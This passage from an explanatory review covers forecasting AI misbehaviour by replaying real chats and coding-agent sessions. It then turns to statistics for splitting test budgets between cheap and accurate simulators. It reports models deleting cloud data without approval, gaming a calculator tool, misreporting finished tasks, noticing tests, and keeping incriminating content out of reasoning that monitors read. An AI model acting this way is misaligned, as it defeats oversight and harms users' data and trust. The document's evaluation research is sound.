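The first factor on the right compares results for the same model and source of conversations, so a ratio far from 1 suggests that the environment is causing the error. In the second factor, only the conversations differ. The two errors can partly cancel. If the environment halves a rate and the older conversations raise it 1.5-fold, the forecast is only 25% too low.

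The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues had generated the responses with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users. They suspect this ordinary engineering problem was the main cause, and have since fixed it.

The error in the forecast for calculator hacking was almost all bias, so more conversations would not have corrected it. At the real rate, 200,000 responses would contain about 70 cases, while the forecast corresponds to three or four, and that gap is too wide to be due to chance.

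The rarer a behaviour is, the more responses it takes before a bigger sample stops helping. A forecast that is 1.5 times too low misses a third of the real rate. Sampling noise also shrinks to a third of the rate once the sample contains about nine cases. For a behaviour that occurs 20 times in 100,000 responses, that takes 45,000 responses, and beyond that the test environment causes more error than sampling noise does. For a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000, it takes 900,000 responses, so a bigger sample would have improved the forecasts for the rarest behaviours.

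More of the same conversations would not have removed the other error, of up to 2.5-fold, either. A larger sample from GPT-5.2's months in use describes those months more exactly, but people may use GPT-5.4 differently. The researchers had sampled from a long period, and later found that rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the product's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. A shorter, more recent period would probably bring the sample closer to future use but supply fewer conversations, so it suits common behaviours better than rare ones.

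A developer can measure the environment's error before a release by replaying the current model's conversations with that same model and comparing the simulated rate with the real one. To correct the forecast for the new model, the developer can multiply the current model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the current model's. For hate, GPT-5.2's real rate was 17.8 per 100,000 and its simulated rate was 14.3, while the new model's simulated rate was 25.1. The corrected forecast is 17.8 × 25.1/14.3, or about 31, which is closer to the real rate of 39 than the direct forecast of 25. Over the nine disallowed-content behaviours with published figures, this correction would have lowered the average error only slightly, from about 1.5-fold to 1.4-fold. The method works only if the environment distorts both models' rates alike.

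In GPT-5.6's system card, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI compared two simulations in this way to predict changes. It also measured the environment's error for GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.5-fold, and several errors were too large to be noise. OpenAI didn't check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 in the card because it had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison. To avoid this, a developer would have to keep the old simulation running until the real results are in.

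### Replaying the work of coding agents

An agent's work is harder to replay because its next step depends on files, services and failures outside the conversation. Giving an unreleased model live access to those files and services would be risky, so Williams and colleagues had a language model write the tools' replies, as in ToolEmu, but gave this simulator much more information.

They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent, with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 replaced the original model for the last turn, which can include many tool calls, and a copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. This tool simulator had four aids:

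- the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical reply, including any error message
- the code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator could run commands
- a searchable database of tool calls and replies from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

Another copy of GPT-5.4 tested the result by trying to pick the real ending from two, one real and one simulated, that followed the same opening. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four. The ideal is 50%.

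The second aid should prevent many of the data errors that Liu and colleagues found in imitated tools, because a simulator that can run commands on a copy of the code doesn't have to predict their results. But the original session helps less when the new model acts differently from the old one, as it probably would if it misbehaved in a new way. The experiment also used only sessions for which OpenAI could recover the complete code.

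The 49.5% may slightly overstate the simulator's realism, because the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other. Later figures are lower. Simulated sessions passed for real 42% of the time when GPT-5.6 Sol was both the agent and the judge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Both figures are still far above most of the realism win rates in the Petri audits, although the judge in those audits compared unrelated transcripts.

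Whether a simulation matches real rates of misbehaviour matters more than whether a judge can tell its endings from real ones. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, the simulated rates were only just within the error bars of the real rates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted an increase in actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI then saw an increase of similar magnitude when it monitored its employees' use of the model. This is the most direct check on an agent forecast so far, but it was not a pure forecast, because some of the replayed sessions came from employees using an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also weak evidence about outside customers, who give agents different work.

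For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal tasks with both the new model and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. The difference is too large to be chance, and using the same tasks for both models removes one source of error. Two other differences between the models make the result harder to interpret:

- Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the various models in the original sessions. Leaving out every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but it may also have recognised tests without mentioning them.
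- The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning. The same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, so some of the drop may be misbehaviour that the monitor couldn't see.

When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify ordinary chats, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of conventional tests. But an agent has more chances to notice that something is wrong, because it interacts with its simulated surroundings many times before it finishes.

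Souly and colleagues also built agent tests from real coding sessions, as did Lim and Neo, but neither group checked whether the rates of misbehaviour in its tests matched those in later use.

### Tests with public conversations

Only the developer has the private conversations that this method needs, so OpenAI made all the published comparisons with real use. To see whether outsiders could do something similar, the researchers replaced the private conversations with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. Predictions based on WildChat were right 63.9% of the time about which of two GPT-5 models would show more of a given behaviour.

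*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to two more models. The real rate was within about a factor of 11 of the prediction in 95% of cases. That is accurate enough to distinguish common failures from very rare ones, but not to show whether a product meets a specific limit. The errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours linked to agents' work, such as misreporting finished tasks. WildChat is mostly short chats, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages. Using all one million of its conversations would reduce the noise but would not add the long tool-based sessions that it lacks.

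Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which graders use to judge whether it meant to deceive. In the original study, the average error for the misconduct categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold when the reasoning was hidden, though that difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll also ran 10,000 WildChat prompts on 15 models from four companies and ranked the models by how often a judge found any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models with published Petri scores, the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This is surprising, since Petri uses invented high-stakes scenarios while WildChat contains everyday requests. Both methods may measure a general tendency to behave well. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as going along with bad requests too easily. In that case,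 the agreement provides little evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour. The judge, an OpenAI model, may also have favoured OpenAI's models.

Zvi Mowshowitz, an outside commentator, welcomes the shift in testing from difficult prompts to real use in *GPT-5.6*, his review of that model's system card. He argues that for content such as hateful statements, how often bad outputs occur in practice matters more than whether a determined user can provoke one. This is a reason to measure that rate, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI measures it accurately.

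### Failures too new or too rare to replay

Deployment simulation can also find unknown failures, since an auditor reads the responses without a fixed list of faults. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later ran the auditor on a simulation of that release, it found the behaviour, so running it before release would have given a warning. The same behaviour later produced the worst forecast, but a simulation can discover a fault without getting its rate right, as long as it produces the fault a few times.

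For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misconduct would occur more than about three times in 100,000 responses, and an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. The conclusion that the prediction held assumes that the auditor never misses a fault that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The auditor did find one fairly common fault in hindsight, but this is limited evidence that it would find others.

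Much rarer failures are hard to catch because simulations would need too many conversations. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A company with hundreds of millions of users could still see failures this rare every day.

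Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often than they occur and then correcting for it, as in importance sampling. OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog describes LASER, a tool that uses classifiers and reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating. Jones and colleagues avoid large samples by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a small one, but they checked their forecasts against larger sets of test prompts, not real use after release.

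All of these methods depend on the old conversations containing situations in which the new model would fail. If a release gives the model a new ability, such as making payments, no user in the old conversations will have asked for a payment expecting the model to make it. Replaying or reweighting those conversations can't show how the model handles such a request, so the developer has to write those scenarios itself.

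## How can an evaluator set the split in practice?

To use the allocation formulas, an evaluator needs to know how many resources an episode uses in each environment and how closely the verdicts correlate. A few runs are enough to measure the resources. Estimating the correlation usually requires a pilot, which is a small first batch of paired runs. In the documentation for NASA's MXMCPy software, the evaluator also runs the pilot first, then calculates the split, generates the remaining scenarios, runs them and forms the estimate.

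### A worked allocation

The numbers in this example are invented. A team testing a warehouse robot has 6,000 units of computing. An episode uses 30 units in the accurate simulator and 1 in the less accurate one. The team draws 60 scenarios at random from the robot's real jobs and runs each in both simulators, which uses 1,860 units.

| | Fails in the accurate simulator | Passes in the accurate simulator |
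|---|---|---|
| Fails in the cheap simulator | 6 | 3 |
| Passes in the cheap simulator | 3 | 48 |

The agent fails in 15% of scenarios in each simulator, and the two verdicts agree in 90% of scenarios, so the agent fails in both simulators in 10%. The correlation between the verdicts is therefore (0.10 − 0.15²)/(0.15 × 0.85), or about 0.61. A high-accuracy run uses 30 times the resources of a low-accuracy run. At that ratio, mixing the two helps if the correlation is above about 0.35, so the team uses both. The best mixture has 4.2 low-accuracy runs for every high-accuracy run. The remaining 4,140 units cover 121 more scenarios in both simulators and 387 in the low-accuracy simulator alone.

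| Plan | Accurate episodes | Cheap episodes | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate simulator only | 200 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Mixture, counting the pilot | 181 | 568 | 2.3 |
| Mixture, discarding the pilot | 121 | 508 | 2.8 |
| Cheap simulator only | 0 | 6,000 | 0.5, plus an unknown bias |

The mixture has a small advantage. The team would need about 242 episodes, or 7,260 units, to get the same standard error with the accurate simulator alone.

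The pilot is too small to justify choosing the last row, which uses cheap episodes alone. It found the same failure rate in both simulators, but with only 60 pairs, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about four points, so the cheap simulator's bias could be as large as eight points in either direction. Cheap episodes alone would beat the mixture only if the bias were less than about 2.2 points. Measuring the bias that precisely would take about 760 paired runs, which would cost nearly four times the team's budget.

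### How far to trust the pilot

The estimated correlation depends on very few episodes. If four of the nine episodes that failed in the accurate simulator had also failed in the less accurate one, instead of six, the correlation would be 0.35. With eight, it would be 0.87. A 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.9, so the pilot doesn't even establish that mixing helps.

Stanley and colleagues found that errors in the estimated correlation cause about three quarters of the variation in how well such a plan performs, and errors in the two simulators' standard deviations cause the rest. They also proved that a given error in the correlation raises the variance by the same percentage at any budget, apart from rounding.

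As in the driving example, planning with the wrong correlation does limited damage. If the true value is 0.3, the team's plan has a standard error of 2.7 points, slightly worse than the 2.5 points from using only accurate episodes. If the true value is 0.9, the plan's standard error is 1.9 points.

Whether the pilot is worthwhile depends mostly on whether its runs count towards the final estimate. If they do, the pilot adds only the 60 units spent on less accurate runs, because the team needs the accurate runs anyway. If the correlation turned out to be low, the team could spend the remaining 4,140 units on accurate episodes and finish with 198 instead of 200. If the team has to discard the pilot, mixing the two kinds of run helps only when the correlation is above about 0.71. A pilot is also pointless when the less accurate environment saves very little, as in the TideSand measurements,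 or when failures are too rare to appear in the pilot.

Dixon and colleagues charge the pilot to the budget and derive its best size. For two simulators with similar failure rates, their formula becomes

q* = B / (c_P + √(c_P·c_L·ρ²/(1 − ρ²))),

where q* is the number of paired runs, c_P the cost of one pair and c_L the cost of a cheap run. In the example it gives 170 pairs, followed by about 725 cheap runs, and a standard error of 2.3 points. Nearly all the accurate episodes would then belong to the "pilot". The team can therefore run the pairs in batches and recalculate q* after each one.

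Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, give a test that is easy to do by hand. They study cheap and expensive raters of model outputs, but the mathematics also applies to simulators. If the correction has a fixed weight of 1, the cheap verdicts help only when their mean squared difference from the accurate ones is below

σ²·c_H/(c_H + c_L).

For yes/no verdicts, the mean squared difference is the share of disagreements. The pilot's share was 10%, below the example's limit of 12.3%, so the cheap simulator narrowly passes. With a weight of 1, the standard error would fall only from 2.52 to 2.45 points.

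Counting the pilot data can bias the estimate and make the confidence interval too narrow. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, used pilots to decide which model answers people should label. When they pooled the pilot labels with the later ones, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also keep their first 200 expensive ratings and combine them with the later estimate according to each part's estimated variance. The result is not quite unbiased for yes/no verdicts, although they describe it as unbiased. If the first batch happens to contain too few failures, its estimated variance is too low, so it gets too much weight and pulls the estimate down. Fixing the weights in advance avoids this bias.

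### Using the same budget to find failures

A team that wants to find failures can skip the pilot and start screening. Suppose it sets aside 900 units to re-run 30 randomly chosen passes from the cheap simulator in the accurate one. If the pilot's rates are right, the other 5,100 units cover 927 episodes in the cheap simulator and accurate re-runs of all 139 that fail. About 93 of those would be real failures, and the sample of passes would reveal one or two more. The accurate simulator alone would find about 30 failures on the same budget. Running the 60-scenario pilot before screening would reduce the total number of real failures found from about 95 to about 70.

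The 900 units find few failures but, like the pilot, they show what the less accurate simulator misses. At the pilot's rates, about 46 of the 788 episodes that passed in that simulator would be real failures. The sample of 30 has a 16% chance of containing none of them, and a sample with no failures would show only that fewer than about 10% of the passes are wrong.

Confirmation uses by far the most units, at 4,170. The team could greatly reduce this by grouping similar failures before confirming them. If the 139 failures fell into 20 groups, confirming two from each would use 1,200 units and leave enough for almost 3,000 more episodes in the less accurate simulator. The risk is that a group may contain both real failures and false alarms.

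Because the team drew its scenarios at random from real jobs, it can still estimate the failure rate from this search, provided it re-runs every cheap failure:

(share of cheap failures × share of them confirmed) + (share of cheap passes × share of re-run passes that failed).

The standard error would be about 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for the mixture, because the second term depends on only 30 runs. For the best estimate, about three quarters of the accurate re-runs should go to episodes that passed in the less accurate simulator, compared with 18% in the search. A team that wants both a good estimate and a useful search can choose a share in between.

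### When the accurate environment doesn't exist yet

Building the accurate simulator leaves less money for episodes. If it costs 2,000 units, the best mixture for the remaining 4,000 has a standard error of 2.8 points. If it costs 4,000, the standard error is 4.0. For a single estimate, building is therefore worthwhile only if the cheap simulator's bias exceeds about 2.8 points in the first case or 3.9 in the second. Spreading the 2,000-unit cost over five software releases would lower the standard error to about 2.4 points.

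The team can't measure the bias with paired runs before it has an accurate simulator. Until then, it could replay a few recorded real jobs in the less accurate simulator, or build only the parts of the accurate one that a few scenarios need. If the team is looking for faults that the less accurate simulator can't produce, the calculation above doesn't apply, and the team has to build the missing feature or test on the physical robot.

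### When human review costs more than computing

Suppose someone has to watch a recording of every episode, which costs 60 units whichever simulator produced it. An episode then costs 90 units in the accurate simulator and 61 in the cheap one, and mixing the two helps only if the correlation between their results is above 0.98. A cheaper simulator is no longer a useful way to save money, so the team should look for ways to review fewer episodes, such as having an automatic judge score all of them and people check a sample.

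Liu, Zou and colleagues compared ways of choosing that sample, using existing human judgments of language models' answers. They recommend starting with a method that needs no pilot. The evaluator sorts the answers into bands by automatic score, has people label the same share of each band, chosen at random, and weights each band's average by the band's size. When a quarter of the answers were labelled, sampling without bands had 7% to 62% more mean squared error than sampling with ten bands, across three sets of human preferences. Using the scores again to correct the final estimate, as a control variate does, would have reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%, even with the best possible weights.

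Labelling more answers where the judge seemed unsure was riskier. Across 19 question-answering systems, the effect ranged from halving the error to raising it by 72%. In the worst case, the judge rated its top-scoring answers as almost certain to be supported by their sources, so the rule cut the number of labels for those answers from 25 to five. People found that only 77% of them were supported. In a safety test, the equivalent mistake would be to stop reviewing the episodes that the judge rates as safe with high confidence.

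With few labels, ten bands can be too many. On one dataset with four groups of tasks, ten bands per group would have left most bands with only two of the 100 available labels, and five bands gave a smaller error.

### When the agent changes

After a software update, the accurate verdicts collected earlier no longer measure the robot's current failure rate, and the earlier estimate of the less accurate simulator's bias may not apply either.

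The old pairs are still useful for planning. Using their correlation of 0.61, the team can go straight to running about 175 accurate and 736 less accurate episodes, all with the new software. If the correlation has fallen to 0.3 and the team keeps the old weight, the standard error will be 2.7 points instead of 2.3.

The best evidence for this kind of reuse comes from model raters. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often one language model's answers beat another's, and took their settings from comparisons between other models. To reach a typical error of five percentage points, they needed about 40% of the budget that expensive ratings alone would have required.

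A new pilot is a weak test of whether the old correlation still holds. With 60 old and 60 new pairs, the correlation would have to change by about 0.4 for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. Knowing what the update changed may be more informative. If it changed how the robot interprets camera images, and the less accurate simulator has no camera, the team should collect new pairs. The team can also re-run the six scenarios on which the simulators disagreed, for 186 units. These runs may show that a known discrepancy has disappeared, but they can't provide a new correlation because they aren't a random sample.

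Telling whether an update made the agent better or worse can take many more runs than roughly estimating one version's rate. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement in a benchmark score takes about nine runs per agent, and the same chance of detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

### What to report

Published guidance covers parts of this process. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends choosing the numbers of test items and trials by weighing statistical power against cost, and checking automatic scores against human judgments on a representative sample. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote it for outside evaluators. It leaves open whether versions of a test that need less computing are good practice,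 so evaluators who use such an environment have to justify it with their own evidence.

That document mainly concerns capability tests and refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to agents. It cites a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers both language models and agents, from setting objectives to reporting results. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents another draft, a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's goals.

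*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on models' chemical and biological capabilities, requires a measure of statistical uncertainty and gives full credit only if the report also states the number of runs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) says developers should also estimate the effect of flaws they can't remove. Mustahsan and colleagues note, however, that many agent benchmarks publish the result of a single run without a confidence interval.

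The number of runs means little unless the report gives the number of scenarios and the number of repeats separately. In a simulated example by Milletarì and Kundu, an agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct standard error for the wider population of tasks is 7.3 points.

For the warehouse robot, a report that lets readers check the split would include:

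- **Costs:** 30 units per accurate episode and 1 per cheap episode, plus any spending on construction and human review, with the pilot included in the total.
- **Scenarios and repeats:** 181 scenarios run once in each simulator, and 387 more run once in the cheap simulator alone.
- **Paired results:** all four counts from the table of passes and failures, not just the 90% agreement.
- **Estimate:** the failure rate, its standard error, the weight on the cheap results and how the team chose it.
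- **Population:** the software version, and the warehouses, months and types of job from which the team drew the scenarios.
- **Missing features:** anything known to be absent from each simulator, such as wet floors or people stepping into the robot's path, and the kinds of failure that the test therefore can't rule out.
- **Search results, if any:** the numbers of scenarios screened, failures confirmed and false alarms, and how many of the re-run passes failed. The team should keep these apart from the failure rate unless it drew the scenarios at random and weighted the results.
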